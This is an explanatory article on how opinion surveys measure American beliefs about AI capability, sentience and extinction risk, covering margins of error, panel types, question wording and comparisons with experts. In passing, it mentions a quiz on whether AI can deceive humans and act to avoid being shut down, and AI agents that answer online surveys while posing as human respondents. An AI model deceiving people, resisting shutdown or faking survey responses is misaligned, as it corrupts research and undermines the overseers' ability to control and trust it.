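# What surveys show about public beliefs on AI capability, sentience and catastrophic risk

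## How surveys measure beliefs about AI

Public-opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) studies what people outside the field believe about it: how capable it is, whether it is sentient (able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain), and whether it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. A polling organisation asks one or two thousand people the same questions and uses their answers to estimate what a whole population thinks, usually the adults or voters of one country. The United States has more of these surveys than any other country. News organisations and universities pay for many of them, and AI companies and groups that campaign for regulation, which have a stake in the answers, pay for others.

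Survey results on AI often look contradictory. Worry about AI can seem nearly universal in one poll and nearly absent in another. This is usually because the pollsters reached different people or asked a different question.

### Panels and weights

Most AI polls now run online, using panels of people who take surveys regularly. For a probability panel, the organisation draws addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, runs one called AmeriSpeak and polls jointly with the Associated Press under the name AP-NORC. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), the main list covers about 97 percent of US households, and NORC contacts the selected households by post, email and telephone and on the doorstep. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. They may have clicked on an advertisement or joined a website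 that pays for completed surveys, so nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in the sample.

Neither kind of panel matches the population exactly. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. If graduates make up half of a sample but 35 percent of the population, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 vote.

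The correction works only if the non-graduates who answered think like the non-graduates who didn't. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, show how it can make a survey less accurate. If the less educated people who take a political survey are unusually interested in politics, giving their answers more weight exaggerates the public's interest in politics. Interest in technology could distort an AI survey in the same way.

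### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample misses the true figure by some amount through luck. The margin of error describes that luck: if a pollster drew the sample again and again, about 95 of every 100 estimates would land within the margin of the true figure. In a simple random sample, where everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the margin for a result near 50 percent is

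98 / √n percentage points,

where n is the number of respondents. (The 98 is 1.96, the multiplier for 95 percent confidence, times 50, the standard deviation in percentage points of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly.)

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can shift it. The design effect measures this loss of precision. NORC defines it as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

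For AP-NORC's September 2026 poll on the pace of AI development, for example, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 2,140 interviews and a margin of error of 2.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 98/√2140, or about 2.12 points. Squaring the ratio of the two margins (2.9/2.12) gives an implied design effect of nearly 1.9. The effective sample is then about 1,140, a little over half the number of people interviewed.

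In the same month the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico, asking among other things whether AI might destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an agency report of the poll, gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. That equals 98/√2064, which makes almost no allowance for weighting. CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov also interviewed 2,064 adults, in May, but reported a margin of 2.7 points. Their published calculation uses a design effect of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The CV was about 0.8, so the design effect was roughly 1.6. The Politico poll is therefore probably not the most precise of the three, even though its stated margin is the smallest.

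Anyone can repeat the check on a poll that reports its sample size and margin of error. The margin in *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, fully allows for the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, reports its design effect.

| Poll (all 2026) | Interviews | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
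|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| CBS News/YouGov, May | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1,320 |
| Public First for Politico, September (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1,980 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 540 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 790 |

Margins of error are larger for subgroups than for the whole sample. In its July 2026 poll of 1,165 adults, AP-NORC reports a margin of 3.7 points for the whole sample, 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. The margin for the difference between Democrats and Republicans is larger than the margin for either party, at about 8 points. A 5-point partisan gap in a poll of that size could therefore easily be due to chance.

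Margins of sampling error are less reliable for opt-in panels because the theory behind them assumes random selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the profession's main US body, lets pollsters report precision for such samples only if they describe the statistical model behind the figure and how they validated it (AAPOR, *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). Many pollsters don't provide these details. In *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer goes further and advises buyers of opt-in surveys to reject any claim of a calculable margin of sampling error.

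### Errors that the margin leaves out

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three probability panels with three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 people. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave all six the same questionnaire and checked the results against government figures on 28 subjects such as voting, health and work. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who say yes to nearly everything. In the opt-in samples, 8 percent of adults and 15 percent of those under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2 percent on the probability panels. In AI polls, these false answers matter most on questions where few people would truthfully say yes, such as whether sentient AI already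 exists.

Enns and Marshall dispute the usual conclusion from such tests. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of survey, so they have a commercial interest, but their case is serious. They say response rates for the most rigorous probability surveys are 1.6 to 3.4 percent. (AP-NORC reports a cumulative 7.4 percent for its July poll, because about a quarter of the households it approached had joined the panel and about 30 percent of the members it invited completed the survey.) When so few people answer, random selection does little to guarantee that the respondents are representative. All 81 probability polls in a set from the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Enns and Marshall also object that Pew's opt-in samples used crude quotas, and that two of the three came from marketplaces that pool other firms' panels.

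That last objection seems right, since three samples can't represent every opt-in panel. But Enns and Marshall propose checking a firm's record against known outcomes, and there are none for attitudes to AI. The type of panel therefore remains a useful rough guide to accuracy. If an opt-in poll and a probability poll on AI differ by five points, the difference in panels alone could explain it.

A newer problem is that AI agents can now fill in questionnaires, so some of the answers in a survey about AI may come from AI. Zhang and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran detection tests on seven platforms, and between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents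 from ten platforms and found that agents made up 1 percent or less on every platform except Amazon's MTurk, where they made up 11 to 16 percent. Gordon works for Prolific, one of the platforms in this market. The two teams used different tests, and nobody has established whose estimates are closer to the true rate.

### A direct test on AI attitudes

Pew's benchmarks covered topics such as smoking and voting. The Sentience Institute, a US research group that studies attitudes to sentient AI, compared two samples on questions about AI. In November and December 2024, it gave its regular questionnaire on the moral standing of AI to 1,099 US adults recruited through Ipsos and other commercial panels, and to 1,510 from Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. The first sample had quotas for age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. The second used Prolific's "Representative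 Sample" setting.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that Prolific respondents' answers differed significantly from the comparison sample's on 82 percent of the items. Prolific respondents showed less moral concern for AI (an average of 2.51 on the institute's index, against 2.94) and saw it as less of a threat (4.47 against 4.72). Fewer of them wanted a ban on developing sentient AI (57 percent against 66), and fewer believed that sentient AI already exists (11 percent against 17). Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points in samples of this size, so the 9-point gap on the ban reflects who was in the samples.

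Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in traits such as familiarity with AI, education and politics could explain only 4 percent of the gap in moral concern between the two samples. On Prolific, 64 percent had held a conversation with an AI or robot, against 29 percent in the other sample, and the Prolific group was also more educated and more liberal. On several other measures, the Prolific sample's makeup should have raised its scores, but they were lower. The researchers hadn't measured whatever separates the two groups, so reweighting Prolific data by the usual traits would not remove the gap.

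However, the "nationally representative" sample also came from commercial panels, and is called that because it used a longer list of quotas. The comparison shows that two volunteer samples can differ by 9 points on an AI question. It gives some reason to trust the better-balanced sample, but a probability panel might have produced a result different from both.

### What the form of the question does

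The Sentience Institute asked both of its samples the same questions. Pollsters working separately rarely use identical questions, and each form of question skews the results differently.

Many surveys ask how concerned people are. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 percent "very" concerned and 35 percent "somewhat" concerned. People can easily be somewhat concerned about something they think is improbable, so concern scales tend to produce high figures. These scales don't measure how probable people think the danger is.

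Asking people how likely an outcome is comes closer to measuring what they believe, though "somewhat likely" means different things to different people and pollsters often set no date. In a 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll that Android Central summarises, 64 percent of Americans thought it likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can, 60 percent that it will help solve problems like curing cancer, 63 percent that humans will lose control of it and 53 percent that it will destroy humanity. Someone could consistently believe all four, but the percentages are so close for such different outcomes that some respondents were probably just agreeing that AI will have large effects.

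Asking for a numerical probability removes the vagueness but creates other problems. People with no idea often say 50 percent, and many find it hard to express a chance well below 1 percent, so averages for unlikely events come out too high. The mean and median can also differ widely, though both describe the answers accurately. If 80 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and the other 20 put it at 50 percent, the mean is 10.8 percent and the median is 1 percent. Pauketat and colleagues report medians for people's guesses of how many years away sentient AI is.

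Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree with statements are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what the statement says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10 percent. Acquiescence may help explain why, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position but could also result from acquiescence. The effect of wording also depends on the sample, because bogus respondents tend to agree too. Langer cites 2026 research by Pape and Price, who found smaller wording effects in probability panels than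 in opt-in ones.

A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, so they can't simply agree with a statement. The result then depends a good deal on which alternatives the survey offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent of voters would ban a local data center if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, 38 percent would, even though the ban was worded the same way. The results also don't show how many people like neither option.

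Ranking measures salience, or how important people consider an issue compared with others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The title overstates this result because it counts voters as not caring about AI if they care about it but worry more about two other issues, such as prices and health care.

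People asked about something they've never considered will often give an opinion anyway, and the surest way to see this is to offer them a "not sure" option. When Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) did so, 16 percent chose it, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. In AP-NORC's September poll, where the three opinions account for nearly everyone, Labow reports about a quarter for "about the right pace" and 8 percent for "too slowly". The share saying "too quickly" was almost the same in both, at 63 and 64 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the polls are seven months apart and use different panels, but people who say the pace is about right or too slow seem to hold their opinions less firmly.

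### When a belief counts as wrong

Surveys also serve as evidence that the public overestimates or underestimates AI, and that requires something to compare the answers with.

Beliefs about what present AI can do are checkable, at least in principle, by testing whether a system can do a given task. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, scored US adults on their knowledge of AI's abilities. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged whether it can act to avoid being shut down. However, the institute wrote the answer key, and the answers to questions like these depend on how one interprets laboratory experiments. The key also goes out of date, so someone who correctly described the systems of early 2025 and hasn't updated their beliefs since would now underestimate today's systems.

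Researchers can't mark predictions about AI as right or wrong until the predicted time has passed. Until then, they can compare the public's expectations with the forecasts of AI experts or professional forecasters, but those forecasts may turn out to be less accurate than the public's guess. If most people expect AI to gain some ability within five years and most experts say twenty, the comparison shows only that the two groups disagree.

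Beliefs about sentience are even harder to check, because the passage of time may not settle them. Scientists and philosophers have no agreed test for whether a system has experiences, and surveys don't all define sentience in the same way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) examines the beliefs of both AI researchers and the public. Where the two groups differ, the researchers may know far more about how the systems work, but they have no way to detect experience either.

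## How public views of AI capability compare with experts and with measured performance

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), details the method. The polling firm Morning Consult drew the adults from an opt-in panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled staff in every department itself and left their answers unweighted.

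### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The first questions listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each one as well as a skilled professional. They asked about what is technically possible, regardless of whether anyone would use AI for the task. The public and the experts largely agreed on what AI can do now. The survey didn't compare their answers with measured performance, so the agreement doesn't prove either group right. But people who work with the newest models all day should know what those models can do, and if the public largely agrees with them, most Americans' views of current AI are probably not badly out of date.

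The groups disagree much more about the future, and about their own work.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A work task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (adults: those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 (adults: those with jobs) | 5% | over half |
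| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 (adults: those with jobs) | 28% | 75% |

The Nobel question is the cleanest measure of disagreement because everyone was asked about the same event. But the 39 percent figure excludes adults who answered "don't know", whom Anthropic dropped from the results. They made up between 12 and 21 percent of the adults, depending on the question. If the Nobel question was typical, 31 to 34 percent of all the adults who saw it expected such a discovery by 2030. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

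Answers to the questions about people's own work reflect differences in their jobs as well as their beliefs about AI. A home care worker who says 20 percent and a programmer who says 80 percent may both be right, and may agree about AI. Answers about time saved also depend on the job, and both groups relied on their impressions, since nobody timed their work. Anthropic asked what AI could do, but *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes staff as expecting AI to "take over" 75 percent of their work. That is a stronger claim, because an employer may not hand AI everything it is able to do.

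In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the public and the staff have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of what AI can do. That is plausible, but someone who generally expects AI to change everything could also give high numbers on both questions without having reasoned from one to the other.

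Anthropic also fed each person's answers into an economic model to estimate US economic growth in 2030 if they were right. According to the Korean summary, the median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff, a rate at which the economy would double in under four and a half years. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. The public gives a lower figure when asked about growth directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median member of the public forecast 2.5 percent a year, as did the median academic economist and the median employee of an AI company, though the median respondent in every group also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. (The public sample was small, at 401 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.) People can therefore expect AI to become much more capable without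 expecting the growth that an economic model derives from it.

### Are the staff a good yardstick?

Anthropic chose its staff for the comparison because they build and use advanced AI every day. This gives them experience that most Americans don't have. Zhou reports that by August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) logged six times as many working hours inside the company as its employees did, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's repository.

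There are also reasons to discount the staff's forecasts. They chose to work for a company whose success depends on AI becoming more capable, and people who doubted that it would were less likely to apply. Sceptics on the staff may hesitate to express their doubts in a poll run by their employer. The sample covers every department, so it includes people who know no more about AI research than an attentive outsider. I would trust the staff's account of what present models can do more than their prediction about 2030. The 91 percent figure also comes from a single company, so it doesn't represent expert opinion as a whole.

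The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a survey of Claude users that Anthropic began in April 2026. About 9,700 users estimated how much of their work AI could already do. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33 percent said AI could do 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent said 60 to 90 percent, and 4 percent said it could do their whole job. The headline overstates this, because the largest of those groups starts at 30 percent of tasks. About 18 percent of Claude users think AI can already do 60 percent or more of their work, while hardly any US workers expect it to reach 80 percent by 2030. Using AI may raise people's estimates, or people whose work suits AI may be more likely to use it. Both are probably true, and a survey taken at one time can't separate them.

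### What AI can do at work and what people want it to do

Anthropic's other large survey did not include its staff. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the Anthropic Public Record in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, but this covers only random sampling error, and the sample comes from an opt-in panel.

Respondents rated how well AI could perform each of 14 workplace tasks today. They gave it the highest marks for research, at which 75 percent rated it at least as good as humans, and the lowest for service and support, at which 44 percent did. These figures combine the top three points of a five-point scale, so anyone who chose the midpoint for lack of a strong opinion is counted as thinking AI matches humans. The share who actually think so is probably lower.

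No one can say whether 75 percent is too many, because "research" might mean looking up train times or designing a clinical trial, and the comparison with "humans" doesn't specify which humans. A benchmark would need a defined task and a specific group of people for comparison.

Respondents also said how much AI involvement they would prefer in the same tasks in their own jobs. For most tasks, a majority wanted none. Even for research and data analysis, which they thought AI did best, nearly half wanted none. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must think AI is as good as a human at research and still not want it in their own work. The better people thought AI was at a task, the more of them would accept it there. But much of the reluctance doesn't come from underestimating AI, so better information about its abilities wouldn't remove it.

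### Worry about jobs

In the same survey, 64 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI displacing jobs, more than were worried about any other harm on a list of 20. The share was 54 percent among people who use AI at work every day and 70 percent among those who don't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that users may have learned to work alongside AI or seen its limitations.

Education can't explain why daily AI users are less worried than non-users, and it may make the gap look smaller than it is. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high-school education or less, and other surveys find that graduates use AI more often, so education alone would make daily users more worried than average. Enthusiasm could explain the gap, because people who like AI are more likely to use it every day. About 6 percent of the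 sample used AI daily both at work and at home, and this group was less worried about every harm on the list, including harms they would learn nothing about from using AI at work.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no such difference. On average, US workers put the chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent, whether or not they used it at work. The two results are compatible because Anthropic asked about job loss in general and singled out daily users, while Hartley and colleagues asked workers about their own jobs. Using AI may make people less worried about the economy without making them much more confident about keeping their own jobs.

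An average of 20 percent looks too high. It would be accurate only if one worker in five lost a job to AI in two years. In the summer of 2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), and three times as many said they had received a promotion or advancement related to AI. Job losses of 3 percent in about three and a half years come to less than 1 percent a year, and 20 percent in two years would be about twelve times that rate.

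Dixon's question could miss a lot. Employers don't always explain why they cut a job, young people can't report losing jobs that companies never advertised, and a sample of workers may leave out people who lost their jobs and haven't found another. On the other hand, careless yes answers in an online panel could inflate the 3 percent figure. These errors would not fully explain a twelvefold gap. The fear could still come true if job losses speed up sharply, but it is a large overestimate of the pace so far. Part of the overestimate may come from unsure people answering 50 percent.

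### What conference researchers expect

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* used a much broader group of experts. It surveyed 5,410 US adults from Pew's probability panel in August 2024 and, over the following weeks, 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 percent and 23 percent.

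Pew couldn't weight its expert sample because no official figures exist on the makeup of the AI expert population, and the sample's makeup affects the result. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, which would still leave a gap of more than 30 points with the public.

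Most of Pew's questions are about whether AI will do good rather than how capable it will be, so the answers don't show that the public underestimates AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most office work may dread it for that reason. The public expects larger job losses from AI than the experts do, with 64 percent thinking it would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, against 39 percent of the experts. By June 2026 the public's figure had risen to 71 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*.

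The experts in Pew's survey are far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, and fewer of them expect job losses. Anthropic, however, found that within each group, people who expect more from AI also expect more unemployment. One reason fewer experts expect job losses may be that they think AI will also create work, since 19 percent of them predicted more jobs overall, compared with 5 percent of the public. A person's view of AI's abilities does not determine what they think it will do to employment.

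When Pew asked about particular occupations, experts and the public often gave similar answers. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The main exception was truck drivers: 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for them, compared with 33 percent of the public. The answer depends heavily on whether people think vehicles will drive themselves, so this question comes closer than most of Pew's to measuring beliefs about capability.

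Pew's survey also found that the public was about as concerned as the experts about people getting inaccurate information from AI, with 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts highly concerned. But people with this general concern can still believe a particular false answer, or not know which kinds of question produce the most errors. The Future of Life Institute's quiz comes closer to testing what people know, although the institute wrote the answer key itself.

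### Forecasts with numbers attached

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, known as LEAP. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the public expected slower progress than these experts in 71 percent of the forecasts about capability and matched them in 9 percent.

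The median expert forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10 percent for the public. The AI Index's list of highlights mistakenly gives the expert figure as 80 percent, but the body of the same chapter gives 18 percent, as do Murphy and colleagues. The 8-point gap between experts and the public is smaller than the disagreement among the experts, a quarter of whom predicted more than 30 percent.

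A share of work hours is also easy to confuse with a share of workers. Hartley and colleagues estimate that the percentage of US workers using generative AI was in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. Someone who uses it for one hour of an eight-hour day counts as a full user in that estimate, but only an eighth of their day counts towards the share of work hours. The public's 10 percent is a share of hours, so it isn't absurdly low even if more than a third of workers use AI.

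Stanford HAI reports that experts' median forecast for the share of ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles by 2030 was 8 points above the public's. Experts' median forecast was also that 30 percent of US adults would use an AI companion daily by 2040, compared with the public's forecast of 20 percent. Pew's survey, which used a different sample and different questions, also found that Americans expect less from self-driving cars than experts do.

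Broadly, the public expects slower technical progress than experts do, but downsides that are as large or larger. Its forecast of AI's electricity use was higher than the experts'. In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 68.4 percent of experts and 66.7 percent of the public thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9 percent of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

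Experts' forecasts can be wrong, but their record over short periods is reasonable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the actual results on five tests. The forecasts were about right on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks. They were fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. These forecasters weren't the LEAP panel, and a year is much shorter than the time to 2030 or 2040. Still, their one large miss was an underestimate, which is slight further evidence that people who expect even slower progress are too cautious.

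### Mathematics and easy pictures

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert put the chance at 60 percent by 2040. Stanford HAI reports that the public gave a higher probability than the experts for 2030.

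On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

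A forecast of 60 percent by 2040 isn't refuted when the event happens early, but the public's forecast was closer to the outcome. I doubt that this was insight, because the experts' median forecast for AI's accuracy on FrontierMath in 2030 was 25 points higher than the public's. I see little reason why an AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, would do badly on a collection of less difficult ones. Probably, people who don't know how hard a Millennium Prize problem is have less reason to doubt that a computer could solve one, and few of them had a settled view of AI's mathematical ability.

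Opinion may have moved a little with events. Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 adults on September 17–24, shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The Korean summary reports that the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent. The increase is probably larger than chance would produce in samples of this size, but nothing in the survey connects it to the announcement.

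People can still argue about whether the 39 percent or the 61 percent were right in August, because the survey left respondents to decide what "Nobel-level" meant and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The doubters were wrong within three months if the Riemann hypothesis counts, but the question could stay open for a long time if the standard is a new drug or a new law of physics, since Nobel committees often take decades to recognise a discovery.

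The same generation of models still makes mistakes that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Some model had already got each question wrong before it was selected, so the test makes AI look worse than a random set of easy questions would.

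This unevenness makes surveys that ask how AI compares with humans hard to interpret. Someone who has watched a chatbot misread a simple diagram and someone who has read about the Riemann hypothesis could choose opposite ends of a five-point scale, and both would have good evidence. A question about a specific task, such as whether AI can read a chart correctly ten times out of ten, would have a checkable answer. The 14 categories in the Public Record are too broad to check this way, and so is "your own work", which differs for each respondent.

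## Surveys on whether AI is sentient

The Sentience Institute began asking Americans about sentient AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and has repeated the questions four times in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) lists the number of adults surveyed in each wave: 1,232 in November and December 2021, 1,169 between April and June 2023, 1,099 in November and December 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Each wave uses a new sample, so the results can show changes in public opinion but not which individuals changed their minds.

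The institute has a stake in the answers because it wants people to widen their "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests they take into account. Its 2026 results show moral concern for AI falling, contrary to that goal.

### The AIMS questions

In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), respondents read that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", and that "robots/AIs" covers anything intelligent that humans build, with or without a body, including computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. The main question is whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, with the possible answers yes, no and not sure.

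In 2021, 18 percent of survey respondents said AI was sentient. The share was about one in five in 2023 and 17 percent in both 2024 and 2026. Far more people are unsure. Pauketat and colleagues report that 38 percent weren't sure in 2024, while 45 percent said no. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 35 percent said yes, 25 percent said no and 40 percent weren't sure.

The 17 percent may be too high. AIMS uses commercial opt-in panels, and if 8 percent of its respondents say yes to nearly everything, as in Pew's tests, they account for almost half of those who say sentient AI exists. Pauketat and colleagues also acknowledged in 2022 that a questionnaire all about sentient AI probably implies that it is possible.

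Most other AIMS questions ask people how far they agree with a statement, and the institute excludes anyone who chose "no opinion" from the percentages. In 2021, about 17 percent chose it for the group of statements that includes "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", so the 75 percent who agreed with that statement were about 62 percent of everyone interviewed. For the question about current AI, the institute includes people who are unsure. If it excluded them, the 2024 share who think AI is already sentient would be 27 percent instead of 17.

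### Which changes are larger than chance

Between 2021 and 2026 the share who think some current AI is sentient fell by one point. Each wave has its own sampling error, so the margin of error for the change has to combine the two:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. For 18 percent of 1,232 people and 17 percent of 1,344, the margin is 2.9 points. Weighting makes the margin slightly larger. The 2021 wave had a design effect of 1.31 and an effective sample of 942. If the 2026 wave had the same design effect as the 2024 wave (1.07), the margin is 3.2 points. The one-point change is well within that margin, and the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. Belief in sentient AI has therefore been roughly stable, though not necessarily constant.

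The same calculation for other items, leaving out people with no opinion at the 2021 rates, gives the following.

| | 2021 | 2026 | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% | −1 | 3 |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 64% | −11 | 4 |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle | 48% | 37% | −11 | 5 |
| Supports welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | 51% | −8 | 5 |
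| Supports a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% | +11 | 4 |

The fall in the respect item is about five times its standard error, a change that chance in sampling would produce less than once in a million tries. The margins of error are only approximate for opt-in panels, but the institute has used similar recruitment quotas throughout, and a bias that stays constant mostly cancels out when waves are compared. AI agents filling in questionnaires could cause a bias that grows from wave to wave, which would not cancel out.

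Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) made 93 comparisons with 2021 in the second *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Four or five of these would pass an ordinary significance test by chance even if opinions had not changed. After correcting for this, they found nine significant changes.

Respondents rate how much capacity current AI has for emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality, each from 0 to 100. Ratings for emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but had fallen back to their 2021 level by 2026, although far more people were using AI by then. The rise may not have been large, since analytical thinking was the main source of the overall increase, according to the 2023 report. Ratings can also change without changing people's yes/no answers about whether AI is sentient. Someone whose rating for feelings goes from 10 to 20 would probably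 answer no both times.

### When people expect sentient AI

AIMS respondents also guess how many years it will be until AI is sentient. The median was 10 years in 2021 and 5 years in 2023, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the institute had changed the instructions. In 2021 people typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and in 2023 the codes were swapped. Anyone who typed 0 without reading carefully was left out of the 2021 median, which excludes "never", but counted as "already" in 2023, which lowered that median.

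A separate question about how likely sentient AI is within 100 years didn't have this problem, and the average answer rose significantly. Americans probably came to see sentient AI as more likely after ChatGPT, but it is unclear by how many years their expectations moved.

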